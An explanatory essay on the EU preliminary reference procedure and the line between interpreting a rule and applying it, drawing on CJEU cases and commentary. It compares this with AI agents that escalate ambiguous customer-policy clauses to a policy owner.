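# Separating the interpretation of a rule from its application when a question is escalated

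## What does it mean to send a rule question upward and keep the case?

A preliminary reference is a request from a national court to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) for a ruling on the meaning or validity of EU law. The national court, called the referring court, makes the request while its own case is pending. The CJEU answers with a preliminary ruling, and the referring court then decides the case in light of that answer.

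In a preliminary reference, a judge who doubts the meaning of a rule sends that question to a higher court and keeps the case. This separates interpretation from application, which judges usually do together. Interpretation is saying what a rule means for a class of situations, and application is deciding whether the facts of one case fall under the rule as interpreted, and with what result. The judge could instead settle the doubt alone, at the risk of a reading that other courts do not share. A legal system could also let the judge pass the whole case to the higher court.

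Firms that use AI agents face a similar choice. An AI agent here is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks under a written policy. For example, it might read a customer's request, look up the order, and grant or refuse a refund. Sooner or later it meets a clause that two sensible people would read differently. It can then pick a reading, hand the case to a human, or ask whoever has authority over the policy what the clause means and finish the case itself. The last option is a small-scale version of the European arrangement, and the European courts have a long record of using it.

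### What Article 267 provides

National judges hear most disputes about EU law. Polish and Portuguese borrowers who think their loan contracts are unfair sue in their own countries' courts, even though they rely on the same EU directive on unfair terms. Without a common interpreter, the directive could come to mean something different in each country. The European Parliament's briefing *Preliminary reference procedure* lists uniform application among the purposes of the mechanism, along with helping national courts with questions of interpretation and checking whether the acts of EU institutions comply with the treaties. *Preliminary Rulings on the Interpretation of Union Law* (Lenaerts, Gutman and Nowak, 2023) describes a further effect, which is to keep member states within EU law indirectly. Once the Court has said what an EU rule requires, a national judge can see whether a national law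 conflicts with it.

The legal basis is *Article 267* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the Union's two main treaties. When a question about the interpretation of EU law comes up before a national court, that court "may" ask for a ruling if it considers a decision on the question "necessary to enable it to give judgment". A court whose decisions nobody can appeal "shall" ask. It can decline only under narrow exceptions and must give specific reasons, as the CJEU confirmed in *Case C-767/23 [Remling]* (2026).

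The word "necessary" means that a national judge can send a question about a directive to the Court in Luxembourg only when the judge needs the answer to decide a live dispute. The Court does not give opinions on general or hypothetical questions, even though its answer concerns a rule that applies to many people.

### The steps of a reference

The Court last revised its guidance for national judges in October 2024. The sequence below follows the German text, the CJEU's *Empfehlungen an die nationalen Gerichte bezüglich der Vorlage von Vorabentscheidungsersuchen* (2024).

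The process begins when a national court is unsure what an EU rule means. In a typical example from 2025, Italian courts needed to know what an EU asylum directive means by a "safe country of origin", because large numbers of people from outside the Union were challenging decisions to remove them from Italy. The parties to a case may suggest a reference, but only the national court can make one. The reasoning is that the national judge is responsible for the eventual decision, and so should judge whether an answer is needed and which questions matter. The Court advises judges to wait until they know the facts and the legal problem well enough to describe them precisely, and suggests that it may help to hear both sides first.

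The judge then writes an order for reference, which sets out the dispute, the relevant facts, the national law that may apply, the reasons for doubt, and the questions. The facts need not all be final. The referring court can report what it has found, or at least state the factual assumptions behind its questions. It may not ask the Court of Justice to settle a disputed fact or interpret national law.

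After sending the order, the national court stays the case, which means it suspends the proceedings until the answer arrives. The judge can still order interim measures to protect a party. The judge can also continue with procedural steps unrelated to the question, provided they do not prevent the court from complying with the answer later. The Court of Justice accepted such steps in a judgment of May 2023, which the accounting firm PwC summarised in *National main proceedings may be continued in part during pending preliminary request*. If the parties settle or withdraw, the national court has to tell the Court of Justice promptly, because there is no longer a case to apply the answer to.

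The Court in Luxembourg sends the request to all the member states, which may submit their views. A government with no stake in the dispute may still care a good deal about the answer, since its own courts will be applying it later. In some cases an Advocate General, who is a member of the Court, gives a reasoned but non-binding opinion before the judges decide. The judges usually answer in a judgment. If they have already answered the same question, or the answer follows clearly from earlier rulings, they can reply with a brief reasoned order, which has the same binding force.

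The judges take into account the legal and factual setting as the referring court has described it and try to give an answer that will help resolve the dispute, but they do not apply EU law to it themselves. Under the guidance, the referring court decides the concrete consequences. Krommendijk, in *Between Interpretation and Application of EU Law*, calls this official division of roles clear "at least on paper" but notes frequent complaints that the Court encroaches on the national judge's role.

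Finally, the Court of Justice sends back its answer and the national court resumes the case. The national court settles any facts still in dispute, applies the rule as the Court of Justice has interpreted it, and gives judgment. If a national provision conflicts with EU law, the national court does not apply that provision. It also decides who pays the legal costs of the reference. The preliminary ruling is addressed to the referring court and gives the parties no enforceable order, so only the national court's judgment can award someone money or a residence permit. The Court of Justice asks for a copy of the final decision to see how its answer was used.

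### Whom the ruling binds, and what it costs to ask

A preliminary ruling binds the referring court and any court that hears the same case on appeal, and courts in every member state can use it in other cases. According to Broberg, a professor of law at the University of Copenhagen, there is no doubt today that a ruling has general significance, though some lawyers once thought its force was limited to the original case. The procedure reflects this general significance. When a question is repeated, the Court can dispose of it by brief order because the earlier ruling already contains the answer.

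A large part of the argument for asking a general question is that an answer that served only the original parties would be a slow way to resolve a single dispute. *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, by the Court's Deputy Registrar, Gaudissart, reports that the Court registered 580 new references in 2025, the highest number in five years. Its preliminary ruling cases took 16.9 months on average, slightly less than the 17.2 months of 2024. The Court has an urgent procedure, suited for example to cases in which someone is in detention, but used it in only four cases in 2025. For almost everyone else, a reference adds well over a year to a lawsuit.

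The figure of 580 excludes references passed to the General Court, the other court within the same institution as the Court of Justice. Since 1 October 2024 the General Court has handled references that fall wholly within six technical areas. National judges still send every request to the Court of Justice, which sorts them. The CJEU announced in *The rules on the transfer from the Court of Justice* (2024) that the General Court's rulings would have the same value as those of the Court of Justice, subject to an exceptional review where a ruling seriously endangers the unity or consistency of EU law. The General Court received 65 references this way in 2025, so national courts sent 645 in all.

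### The same roles inside a firm

In a firm, the AI agent plays the role of the referring court. It has the customer's account of events, the order record, and the power to decide the case. The policy owner, the person or team with authority to say what a written policy means, plays the role of the Court of Justice.

| Role or document | In the European Union | In a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Handles and decides the case | Referring court | AI agent |
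| Says what the rule means | Court of Justice | Policy owner |
| Carries the question | Order for reference | Escalated question |
| Carries the answer | Preliminary ruling | General clarification |

An escalated question is one about a policy's meaning that the agent sends to the policy owner instead of settling it alone. The policy owner can answer with a general clarification, which is a rule for a class of cases, or with a case decision, which covers only the case at hand. Nothing in a firm's structure prevents the second kind of answer. Unlike the Court of Justice, which is not a court of appeal and cannot take over the national dispute, a policy owner normally has the power to take over an agent's work.

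The comparison is also loose in other ways. A policy owner who dislikes what a clause turns out to mean can usually rewrite it, whereas the Court cannot amend a treaty. A body must be independent, among other things, to count as a court that may refer a question, and the Court of Justice has no stake in whether the borrower or the bank wins. A policy owner works for the company whose money is at issue, and so in a sense does the agent. No customer will wait seventeen months to hear about a refund, but a policy owner might answer the same afternoon, so asking delays an agent far less than a judge. How much these differences matter depends on what one wants to borrow. The basic idea, that one body can interpret the rule while another decides the case, does not depend on treaties or judicial independence.

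### A coffee machine in "unused condition"

An example based on a real rule will make the roles easier to follow. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents handle unclear retail policies, using material from Amazon's public return policy. One clause it quotes reads: "Items can be returned as long as they are in unused condition". The paper points out that the clause leaves open what "unused" means for a particular item, so different readers can reach different, defensible conclusions about whether the customer may return it.

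The scenario itself is fictional. A customer buys a coffee machine, runs it once to see whether it works, decides not to keep it, and asks to return it. An AI agent handles the request under the clause above.

The agent's decision about whether to give a refund has separable parts. One is whether a single test run counts as use, which is a question about what the policy means. The policy owner can answer it without knowing anything about this customer, and the answer will also apply to the next coffee machine, and perhaps to blenders and power drills, depending on how broadly the owner words it.

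Whether the customer ran the machine only once and whether there are old coffee grounds in the brewing unit are questions of fact, and the policy owner has no special insight into them. The agent has the order record and the conversation with the customer, and it can ask for photographs or wait for the warehouse to inspect the machine. It can do some of this while the policy owner considers its question, much as a national court may continue with steps unrelated to the question it has referred.

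The question of outcome is what the customer should get. Besides passing the customer to a human, an agent in the test that Borkakoty and colleagues built can grant a full refund, a partial refund or a refund by gift card, send a replacement, or refuse. Deciding what "unused" means narrows these outcomes but doesn't always leave only one.

Suppose the policy owner replies that running an appliance once, to check that it works, is not use. Before paying out, the agent still has to confirm that the customer ran the machine only once. If the warehouse finds that the machine has clearly been making coffee for two weeks, the clarification will not help the customer. Now suppose the owner replies that any run is use. The customer's own account then puts the machine outside the clause, and no inspection is needed on that point. But the agent would still have to check whether another part of the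 policy covers the request, such as a rule on faulty goods if the test run revealed a fault. Under either answer, the policy owner has interpreted the rule for appliances in general, and the agent still decides this customer's case.

The rule question and the case are not always this easy to separate. Even in this example, the question "does one test run count as use?" includes a detail of the case, since nobody would have thought to ask about a single test run if this customer had not made one.

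## Where does interpreting a rule end and applying it begin?

Lawyers often picture the division of work as a syllogism, an argument in which a conclusion follows from two premises. The rule, once somebody has interpreted it, is the major premise. The facts are the minor premise, and the outcome is the conclusion. For the coffee machine, it might run like this:

- **Major premise:** a customer may return an unused appliance, and running it once to check that it works is not use.
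- **Minor premise:** this customer ran the machine once, to check that it works.
- **Conclusion:** this customer may return the machine.

The policy owner supplies the first line and the agent supplies the second. The third then follows without anyone having to exercise judgement.

This case is easy because the owner's answer happens to use the same words as the facts. Suppose the owner had replied instead that an item is unused if the shop could still sell it as new. The agent would then have a definition and a fact, but somebody would still have to decide whether a shop could sell a machine as new after it has made one cup of coffee. Lawyers call this step subsumption, which means placing particular facts under a general concept. Most of the argument about where interpretation ends is about who should take this step.

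### Birds, volcanoes and runway debris

*Consorzio Italian Management* began as a dispute over a contract to clean railway stations in Sardinia. Italy's Council of State, which had already made one reference in the case, asked whether new questions from the parties obliged it to make another. In *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 15 April 2021*, Bobek (2021) considered more broadly what kind of question a court of last instance should have to refer. He thought the duty should cover interpretation and leave application to national judges. To show how far practice had moved from this, he traced several legal definitions through later cases.

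One of them concerns air travel. An EU regulation requires airlines to compensate passengers for cancelled flights, unless "extraordinary circumstances" caused the cancellation. In *Wallentin-Hermann*, an early case, the Court of Justice defined the term. An event qualifies if it is not inherent in the normal exercise of the airline's activity and is beyond the airline's actual control. National courts then asked the Court whether each of the following qualified:

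- a collision between an aircraft and a bird
- the closure of part of European airspace after a volcano erupted in Iceland
- a passenger so unruly that the pilot diverted the flight
- damage to a tyre from loose debris on a runway.

The Court had already supplied the major premise of the syllogism, and national judges kept sending it new minor premises. Bobek doubted that ruling on these was still interpretation. He thought that once the Court had stated and confirmed the definition, it had established what the term meant, and a national judge could work out alone whether the term also covered a naked man or a deer on the runway.

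The volcano fits his argument well. No airline controls an eruption or the decision to close the airspace, and it would be odd to call either a normal part of running an airline. The bird strike is harder to classify. Aircraft share the sky with birds and sometimes hit them, so one judge might see bird strikes as part of the ordinary business of flying. Another might think "inherent" covers only problems that arise from the aircraft or how the airline operates it. These judges could agree on every fact of the collision and still disagree because they understand the definition differently.

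The unruly passenger case fits his argument least well. The Court treated such behaviour as extraordinary unless the airline had contributed to it or failed to act on warning signs. A judge could use that condition in other cases, such as when staff let a visibly drunk man board. The words "beyond the actual control" also don't make it obvious that an airline's earlier carelessness should count against it. So the answer added something to the rule, even though the question was about one type of incident.

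Bobek accepted that the Court's answers had been useful to the courts that asked. But he worried that detailed answers may simply provoke more questions, and on this he agreed with an earlier Advocate General, Jacobs.

He found the same pattern elsewhere. EU law requires insurance for the "use of vehicles", which the Court had defined as use as a means of transport. National courts went on to ask about a tractor moving a trailer into a barn, a car door that scraped the next car, and a car that caught fire after standing in a garage for more than a day. The Court had also said that "working time" requires workers to be at a place their employer chooses and available to work. It later considered a firefighter on standby at home who had to be able to reach the station within eight minutes.

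### How general should the question be?

Bobek offered two tests that a judge can use when deciding whether to refer a question and how to word it. He did not claim that there is a clear border between interpretation and application, and he compared the idea to a unicorn.

Under the first, the judge should put the question at "a reasonable and appropriate level of abstraction", which depends on the scope and purpose of the provision. A question is more abstract when it includes fewer details of the particular case. An agent handling the coffee machine could ask whether a customer who bought a red machine on a Tuesday and made one espresso may return it, whether one test run counts as use, or what "unused" means.

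The purpose of the clause helps the asker choose between these. If the firm wants to resell returned goods as new, the colour and the day are irrelevant, but it matters that coffee has passed through the machine. If the firm mainly wants to stop people from borrowing appliances for a weekend, the length of use matters more. But people may disagree about the purpose too, and then the asker has to do some interpreting before the test can help.

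The second test is whether the question is likely to arise again, before the same judge or before judges in other member states. Bobek distinguished this from asking whether the question is legally important. A dull question passes if it comes up every week, while one that arises from a freak accident may not. He thought the test would help judges to word their questions, because they would have to look for the general problem behind the case.

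But whether a question will recur depends on how one describes it. Nobody will ask again about a red machine bought on a Tuesday, but single test runs must happen all the time. The asker therefore has to decide how abstractly to describe the question before testing whether it will recur. Recurrence also can't be enough on its own. Bird strikes recur in every member state, yet the bird strike is one of his examples of a question that courts perhaps need not have sent.

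His full proposal dealt with this by adding two conditions. A national court of last instance would have to refer a general question of interpretation only if the provision had more than one reasonably possible meaning and the Court's earlier rulings did not already answer the question. If either condition was not met, the national court could still refer the question.

The proposal would let national courts reach different outcomes on similar facts. One court might order an airline to pay after a deer ran onto the runway, and another might not. Bobek accepted this because he thought the duty to refer exists to give courts the same rules. He argued that checking that every court applied them correctly would be very difficult even within a single country, where higher courts may review tens of thousands of decisions a year.

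### When a question about a case reopens the rule

Bobek wrote that a question about application "may quickly turn into interpretation" when the referring court wants the Court of Justice to narrow, broaden, qualify or abandon an existing definition. He wanted the referring court to say so openly and explain why its case calls for more than another confirmation of the rule.

In the bird strike case, a judge could ask, "Is a collision with a bird an extraordinary circumstance?" or "Can an event be inherent in an airline's activity if it happens often but comes from outside the aircraft?" Both questions arise from the same facts and the same doubt. The second identifies "inherent" as the word in the definition whose meaning is unclear, and an answer to it would also help in cases involving debris or deer.

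Under his scheme, a court that wants to depart from the Court's definition would have to refer the question. It should explain why it disagrees and, ideally, propose a better approach. Otherwise, a judge could replace the rule while appearing only to apply it.

New facts can also raise another question about what the returns policy means, even after the policy owner has interpreted it. Suppose the owner has said that running an appliance once, to check that it works, doesn't count as using it. An agent handling the return of a blender that was run once can apply that answer, since a blender is an appliance. But if someone ran a coffee machine five times while trying to get the pressure right, the earlier answer doesn't settle whether the machine was used. The agent might reasonably ask whether "once" was meant as a limit or only described the first case.

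### Can anyone interpret without applying?

Some lawyers think the distinction itself fails. Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer, whom Krommendijk quotes, called it "very fine" in a 2004 opinion because it is hard to interpret a rule without also applying it, and vice versa. Donner, a judge at the Court, wrote in 1972 that interpretation and application can be distinguished but not separated, since a judge deciding a case is constantly doing both. Kapteyn, a former judge at the Court, observed in 2008 that the facts partly determine how a court reads a rule, and that the Court's own rulings show this. In a study of who has the final say on EU law, van Harten, Gerbrandy and colleagues quote both men and call the distinction a legal fiction.

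The flight cases give this objection some support, because the two possible meanings of "inherent" are hard to notice until a bird hits an aeroplane and somebody has to decide who pays.

One response, having the interpreter ignore the facts and speak only in general terms, has a poor record. Pescatore's *References for preliminary rulings under Article 177 of the EEC Treaty* (1986) describes an earlier attempt to confine the Court to "abstract" interpretations and says people had long recognised that it produced no useful result. Pescatore, then a judge at the Court, wanted to know as much as possible about a case before interpreting the rule.

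He still thought the two courts had different jobs. He described interpretation and application as successive stages in a single process. The final stage falls to the national court and often calls for real judgement, because the Court's answer may be nuanced or leave some points open. On this account, the Court can look closely at the facts without taking over the decision.

This seems a good reply to the objection. Donner and Kapteyn were describing how a judge thinks. Two institutions can agree on which of them will answer which question, even if nobody can think about a rule without imagining cases. Governments do something similar when they set the age of adulthood at eighteen, although people mature gradually. Krommendijk, too, treats interpretation and application as the ends of a continuum. He finds a two-way split "at times rather unsatisfactory", so when he sorts the Court's rulings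 he adds a middle category for those that mix the two or are hard to place.

Interpretation and application lie on a continuum, and where to divide it depends on the purpose of the division. Bobek wanted courts in different countries to work with the same rules, which is a reason for the Court to stop once further detail would help only the parties. Someone who cared most about the right result in each dispute would want the Court to go further. Wherever the line is drawn, some questions will fall close to it, and competent judges will classify them differently.

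### The English courts and Paul Lasok

English judges faced this problem while the United Kingdom was still in the EU. In *JBW Group Limited v Ministry of Justice* (2012), a Court of Appeal case, a company had bid unsuccessfully for contracts to supply bailiffs, who mainly collect unpaid fines for magistrates' courts. It complained that the ministry had broken procurement rules based on an EU directive. Those rules applied to a "public service contract" but not to a "service concession", in which the provider's reward is the right to exploit the service, either alone or with a payment.

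Earlier rulings from Luxembourg suggested that a contract is a concession if third parties pay the provider and the provider bears the risk of running the service. The bailiffs recovered their fees from the people who owed the fines, and risked getting nothing if those people didn't pay. But it was strange to call these people customers. The ministry also controlled the work closely, and the bailiffs could not find new business or raise their fees. Lord Justice Elias called the question "very difficult" and decided, after some hesitation, that the contract was a concession.

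The Master of the Rolls, the court's senior judge, then considered whether to refer the question to the Court of Justice. Both parties had urged the judges to decide it themselves, and he agreed. In his view the legal principles were clear, and the difficulty lay in applying them to unusual facts. He thought that Article 267 was mainly there to secure uniform principles. Securing the same result in every case would be impossible, he thought, and trying to do so would overburden the Court of Justice. He added that references are slow and expensive and quite often do little to resolve the case. He accepted that one might take a different view if the facts had been common, which is close to the recurrence test that Bobek proposed nine years later.

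The principles may not have been as clear as Elias thought. He had noted that the Court of Justice had never dealt with a provider that carried the risks but had no real opportunity to exploit the service. He also mentioned a water supply case in which that Court had found it unnecessary to define "the right to exploit" precisely. When the Court of Appeal held that tight control and limited opportunity did not prevent a concession, it arguably decided part of what the definition requires. The rarity of the facts seems a better reason for not referring the question than the claim that only application was in doubt.

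Later that year, the English barrister Lasok (2012), in *In principle*, asked whether judges were right not to refer issues of application, and discussed *JBW* together with an earlier decision, *John Wilkins*. The taxpayers in *Wilkins* wanted compound interest on value added tax (VAT) that they had overpaid. They argued that the British system for claiming it might breach the EU principle of effectiveness, under which national procedures must not make EU rights excessively hard to enforce. The judges declined to refer the point. According to Tax Journal, they thought a further reference inappropriate for the moment in light of an earlier one in another case, *Littlewoods*. *Wilkins* is therefore rather weak support for a general rule against referring questions of application.

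Lasok had already argued a similar point as counsel for the taxpayer, Grattan, in *HMRC v Grattan* (2011) in the Upper Tribunal. A lower tribunal had decided to refer a question about compound interest. The tax authority objected that the question was identical to the one in *Wilkins* and concerned only how settled principles applied to British procedure. Grattan replied that the two sides disagreed about what the principles required, so answering the question would require interpreting them.

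The Upper Tribunal agreed that the two questions were the same in substance, but it allowed the reference to go ahead. It thought the question could be read as asking what the principles meant in the special context of tax. Since the lower tribunal had wide discretion to refer, the Upper Tribunal did not have to decide that this was the only possible reading. If the Court of Justice thought it had already answered the question, it could decline to answer it again.

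Grattan's argument suggests a rough way to tell questions of interpretation from questions of application. If people agree on the facts and still disagree about the outcome, there is a fair chance that they understand the rule differently. *JBW* fits this description, since no important facts were in dispute and each side claimed that the same earlier rulings supported its position. This test isn't conclusive, because two shop assistants might agree that "unused" means "fit to sell as new", look at the same coffee machine and disagree about whether it is.

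### What the Court took from Bobek's proposal

The main issue in *Consorzio Italian Management*, which the Court of Justice decided in October 2021, was whether to keep the exceptions from its 1982 *CILFIT* judgment. Under *CILFIT*, a court of last instance need not refer a question if it is irrelevant to the case, if the Court has already interpreted the provision, or if the correct application of EU law is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt.

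Bobek had objected to the last of these, partly because of the words "correct application". A judge who fully understands a rule may still be unsure how to apply it to unusual facts. Read literally, the exception would not excuse that judge from referring the question. That reading blurs the division of work between the courts, and he thought it poorly suited to a duty whose stated purpose is to stop national case law from diverging.

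The Court kept all three exceptions. Koutrakos (2021), in *Consorzio Italian Management e Catania Multiservizi Case C-561/19*, thought it noteworthy that the judges had not endorsed the proposal, and *The CILFIT Criteria Clarified and Extended for National Courts of Last Resort* says they "shored up" the old test. The ruling, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *CJEU Case C-561/19 / Judgment* (2021), still contains the phrase "correct application" but includes neither of Bobek's tests for separating interpretation from application.

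Bobek did get one thing he had asked for, the duty to give reasons for not referring. He wanted it to stop judges from dismissing a party's argument with a single sentence saying that everything was clear.

In its formal ruling, the Court said that the correct *application* of EU law must be obvious, but in the paragraph on giving reasons it said that the *interpretation* must be obvious. The difference would matter to a supreme court with a problem like the one in *JBW*, where the judges thought the principles were clear and the facts were hard. Under the first wording, such a court would apparently have to refer the question, while under the second it could explain why the principles were clear and decide the case itself.

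## How do national courts frame the questions they refer?

A national judge who refers a question to the Court of Justice gets one good opportunity to explain the problem. Passalacqua and Costamagna (2023), in *The law and facts of the preliminary reference procedure*, point out that the judge has no right to take part once the procedure is under way. The parties, the member states' governments and the European Commission (the EU's executive) can all put arguments to the Court, but the judge writes again only if the Court asks for clarification. So the order for reference has to contain both the question and whatever the Court needs to understand it.

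### What the order must contain

Article 94 of the Court's Rules of Procedure requires the judge to include in the order the questions, the facts or factual assumptions, and the national law with any relevant case law. The judge must also explain the reasons for doubt and how the EU rule relates to the national law.

In its 2024 Recommendations to national courts, the CJEU repeats this list and warns that it may reject an order that lacks any of these elements. It adds that ten pages are often enough, and that judges should write simply and leave out anything superfluous because translators have to put the order into every official language of the Union. They do not translate annexes, so if a judge leaves the facts in an attached case file, few of the people who receive the order will be able to read them. *Vade mecum*, by the Court's First Advocate General, Szpunar (2025), gives judges a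 template built on the same elements.

The questions go in a separate part of the order, preferably at the beginning or the end, and must make sense without the rest. The English text of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Recommendations to national courts and tribunals* (2016), an earlier version of the same guidance, reads: "It must be possible to understand them on their own terms". For the coffee machine, "Is the customer right?" would fail this requirement, while "Does running an appliance once, to check that it works, count as using it?" would meet it. A question about a red machine bought on a Tuesday would also meet it, so the judge still has to decide how general the question should be.

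To protect privacy, the Court also asks judges to replace people's names, for example with letters, and to remove other details that could identify them. In 2016 it left this to the judge's discretion. It now asks every judge to do it, because search engines make it pointless to remove a name after the order has gone out to the governments and a notice of the case has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. The facts that matter to the legal question stay in the order.

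### Why a general answer needs facts

The Court of Justice doesn't apply the rule to the dispute, but it still requires national judges to describe the dispute, and it has refused to answer judges who left the facts out. The standard example is *Telemarsicabruzzo*, a 1993 case from Italy. Krommendijk cites it to show that the Court may declare a request inadmissible if the order doesn't adequately describe the facts and the national law. According to Passalacqua and Costamagna, the Court was very lenient at first because it wanted to encourage national judges to use the procedure, and it became stricter as the number of references grew.

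In *OM v MIUR*, the Court rejected a single handwritten page from a judge who pointed to the questions one party had raised and explained nothing else. Under the current guidance, the Court will not process handwritten requests. In less extreme cases, the Court can ask for clarification. It did so in *EBS Le Relais Nord-Pas-de-Calais*, a case about the treatment of waste, but the Dutch judges replied that they couldn't answer in time because they had to hear the parties first. The Court declared the request inadmissible and told them they could send another when they had the information.

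Facts are required mainly because they show which part of a rule is in doubt, as the bird strike did with the word "inherent". A judge who left out the bird strike and asked only what "extraordinary circumstances" means might receive only the existing definition. The facts also let the other governments work out whether the answer will affect them, and so whether to submit their views.

The Court also needs facts to check whether EU law applies. The free movement rules, for instance, generally don't cover a situation confined to one member state. In *Ullens de Schooten*, a Belgian who ran a laboratory in Belgium sued the Belgian state over Belgian legislation. The free movement rules were irrelevant to him, but nobody could tell that from their wording alone.

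Finally, the facts may show that there is no real dispute. In *Foglia v Novello*, an Italian judge referred questions about whether a French consumption tax was lawful. Foglia had sold wine to Novello for delivery in France, and the carrier, Danzas, had paid the tax. A clause in Danzas's contract gave it good reason to challenge the tax in the French courts, but it didn't. Foglia then paid Danzas's bill, including the tax, without protest. The Court concluded that the parties had contrived the lawsuit and declined to answer.

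A sincere question can be inadmissible for a similar reason. In *Miasto Łowicz*, two Polish courts asked whether a new disciplinary regime for judges was compatible with EU law. The judges feared disciplinary proceedings before bodies under the government's influence, but nobody had yet brought any. The Court held the requests inadmissible because the judges did not need the answer to decide the cases in front of them, so their concern remained unresolved.

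Knowing which facts to include is harder. Passalacqua and Costamagna compare two cases about basic social benefits in Germany. In *Alimanovic*, a Swedish mother and her elder daughter lost their jobs after working there for eleven months. The Court considered only the EU directive on residence rights and held that Germany could refuse them benefits. In *Jobcenter Krefeld*, a Polish father had also lost his job, and the German government argued that the two cases were the same. This time the Court relied on an EU regulation that gives a worker's children the right to stay while they attend school. The father was their sole carer, so he could stay too, and Germany had to keep paying the benefits.

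The Alimanovic family also had children. One Advocate General had suggested that the Court mention the regulation and let the German court find out whether they were still at school. The Court didn't mention it, and a different Advocate General later explained that the referring judge hadn't raised the point. Passalacqua and Costamagna find this explanation too formalistic, because the Court has often dealt with points that no judge raised. But they accept that a judge can't always foresee which circumstance will be decisive. That is a reason for judges to include a fact when in doubt, within the ten pages.

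### How the wording steers the answer

The legal scholar Tridimas, whom Krommendijk quotes, wrote that "specificity may be demand-led", meaning that judges who ask about the details of a case tend to get answers about those details. Krommendijk found several examples among the rulings he studied, and he advises judges to think about how abstract their questions should be.

One of his examples, *BONVER WIN*, began with a ban on betting in Děčín, a Czech town about 25 kilometres from the German border. A betting company challenged the town's decree and produced a witness statement that some of its customers came from other member states. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court asked whether the treaty article on the free movement of services applied to this decree. That wording led the Court of Justice to assess the facts itself. It used its earlier case law to conclude that the company's foreign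 customers were not "purely hypothetical", although it could have set out what makes a service cross-border and left the Czech judges to decide. Krommendijk also notes that the Czech court hadn't asked whether the ban was compatible with EU law. The Court therefore didn't address the issue that the company presumably cared about most.

In *AFMB*, a Dutch tribunal had to decide which country's social insurance covered international lorry drivers. The drivers had employment contracts with AFMB, a company in Cyprus, but worked for transport companies in the Netherlands. The decision depended on whether AFMB or the transport companies were their employer. The tribunal referred that question first and added two more in case the employer was AFMB. In one of these, it asked whether the facts of the dispute amounted to an abuse of EU law and, if so, what the consequences were.

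These conditional questions made it hard for the Court to answer in general terms. If it had only described what an employer is, the tribunal wouldn't have known whether it needed answers to the other two questions. Krommendijk thinks the tribunal more or less forced the Court to take a position. The Court decided that the Dutch transport company was the employer, but left the tribunal to verify certain points. It noted that the company had selected the drivers and, in effect, bore the cost of their wages and could dismiss them.

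This answer is very specific, but other courts can use it. To decide who employs a driver, they can ask who chose the driver, who really pays, and who can end the arrangement. A judgment tailored to one case may therefore contain a general rule, if the Court explains which facts it relied on and why. The tribunal's good description of the facts also matters. Krommendijk reports that the Court's assessment caused no trouble afterwards, because the Court had relied on the tribunal's own information.

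In *KS*, by contrast, the referring courts asked the Court of Justice to choose between two readings of an EU directive that competed in Irish legal practice. The readings differed on whether asylum applicants in Ireland could take a job if another member state might be responsible for their claims under the EU's Dublin rules. Krommendijk counts the resulting judgment among the abstract ones. The choice was narrow, but each reading covered a whole class of applicants, so the Court could answer without examining anyone's circumstances.

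Offering two options doesn't always have this effect. Another Czech court asked how to classify a flea treatment for cats under the EU's customs tariff and named two possible headings. The Court chose one, subject to the national court's assessment of the facts, and Krommendijk treats that ruling as case-tailored. Both options were classifications of a single product. To get a general answer, the national court could have asked which feature of a product puts it under one heading rather than the other.

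Judges can also get a more specific answer by insisting on a question that the Court thinks it has already answered. In *Solak*, about social security for Turkish migrant workers, the Court's Registry wrote to a Dutch tribunal about an earlier judgment on identical questions and asked whether it still wanted a reply. The tribunal said it did, and the Court repeated its earlier answer but also discussed Mr Solak's own situation, including that he had given up his Dutch nationality. By contrast, a court in Prague withdrew five of its eight questions in a VAT case, *Herst*, after receiving a similar letter.

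It is hard to say how much of this is due to the wording. A judge faced with a ban in one town has a concrete problem and will naturally ask a concrete question, and the Court might have given the same answer to a more abstract one. Krommendijk finds that the area of law matters too. The argument that wording matters is strongest for *AFMB*, where the conditional questions gave the Court a reason to decide, one it would otherwise have lacked.

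Krommendijk adds that the Court tends to answer abstractly when it has little information. A judge who wants a general ruling might therefore say less about the facts, but if the judge says too little, the Court will decline to answer, as it did in *Telemarsicabruzzo*. It is safer for the judge to describe the facts fully in one part of the order and leave most of them out of the question itself.

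### Sending an answer along with the question

The Court of Justice of the European Union also invites referring judges to "briefly state" how they think it should answer. A suggested answer given with reasons is called a provisional answer. Under the urgent procedure, the rules tell judges to propose an answer as far as they can. The Court explained in its 2016 guidance that this helps the parties and governments work out their own positions quickly.

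For *National Courts Proposing Answers to the Questions Referred for Preliminary Ruling* (2024), Petrić read all 720 orders for reference that the Court received from July 2018 to the end of 2019. In 263 of them (36.5 per cent), the judges gave some indication of their own view, as they are invited to do. In three earlier studies that he cites, one by the political scientist Karin Leijon, the figures ranged from 31.6 to 41.3 per cent.

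Leijon (2020) interviewed Swedish judges for *Active or Passive* and found that lower and high courts differed on whether judges should include their own view of the answer when they refer a question. Most lower court judges thought this was practically mandatory, while high court judges in particular opposed it. One high court judge, quoted in Ideas on Europe's *Swedish judges’ motives in the preliminary ruling procedure*, said that "you have to be impartial until the final decision is made". This is a reasonable worry for a judge who will later have to decide between the same two parties. Other judges leave out their view because they fear criticism or feel that they don't know enough EU law.

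The split between supreme and lower courts isn't the same everywhere. *Mobilising Judicial Voices* (Pivoda and Vlček, 2026) examined all 131 references that Czech courts made between 2004 and 2024, and found that supreme court judges stated their views more often than lower court judges did. Local ideas about how a judge should behave probably explain the differences better than rank does.

Petrić compared the answers judges proposed with those the Court eventually gave, using the 99 orders in which judges had set out full reasoning. The Court reached the same answer as the referring judge on 72 of the 132 questions in these orders, or 54.5 per cent. Courts of last instance did no better than lower courts. Petrić compares the overall result to a coin toss and finds it hard to say whether it is high or low. Judges don't usually refer questions they find easy, so the result may be less disappointing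 than it looks.

The reasoning told him more. He compared the arguments in each order with those in the judgment:

| Overlap between the judge's arguments and the Court's | Questions | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similar or very close | 22 | 22 |
| About half in common | 19 | 18 |
| Few or none in common | 91 | 32 |

Judges who found most of the relevant arguments nearly always reached the Court's answer. This is partly to be expected, since the same arguments tend to support the same conclusion. The Court may also have found the arguments itself or heard them from the Commission, so the agreement doesn't mean that the judges persuaded it. Petrić also noticed that the Court agreed more often with proposals that favoured European integration.

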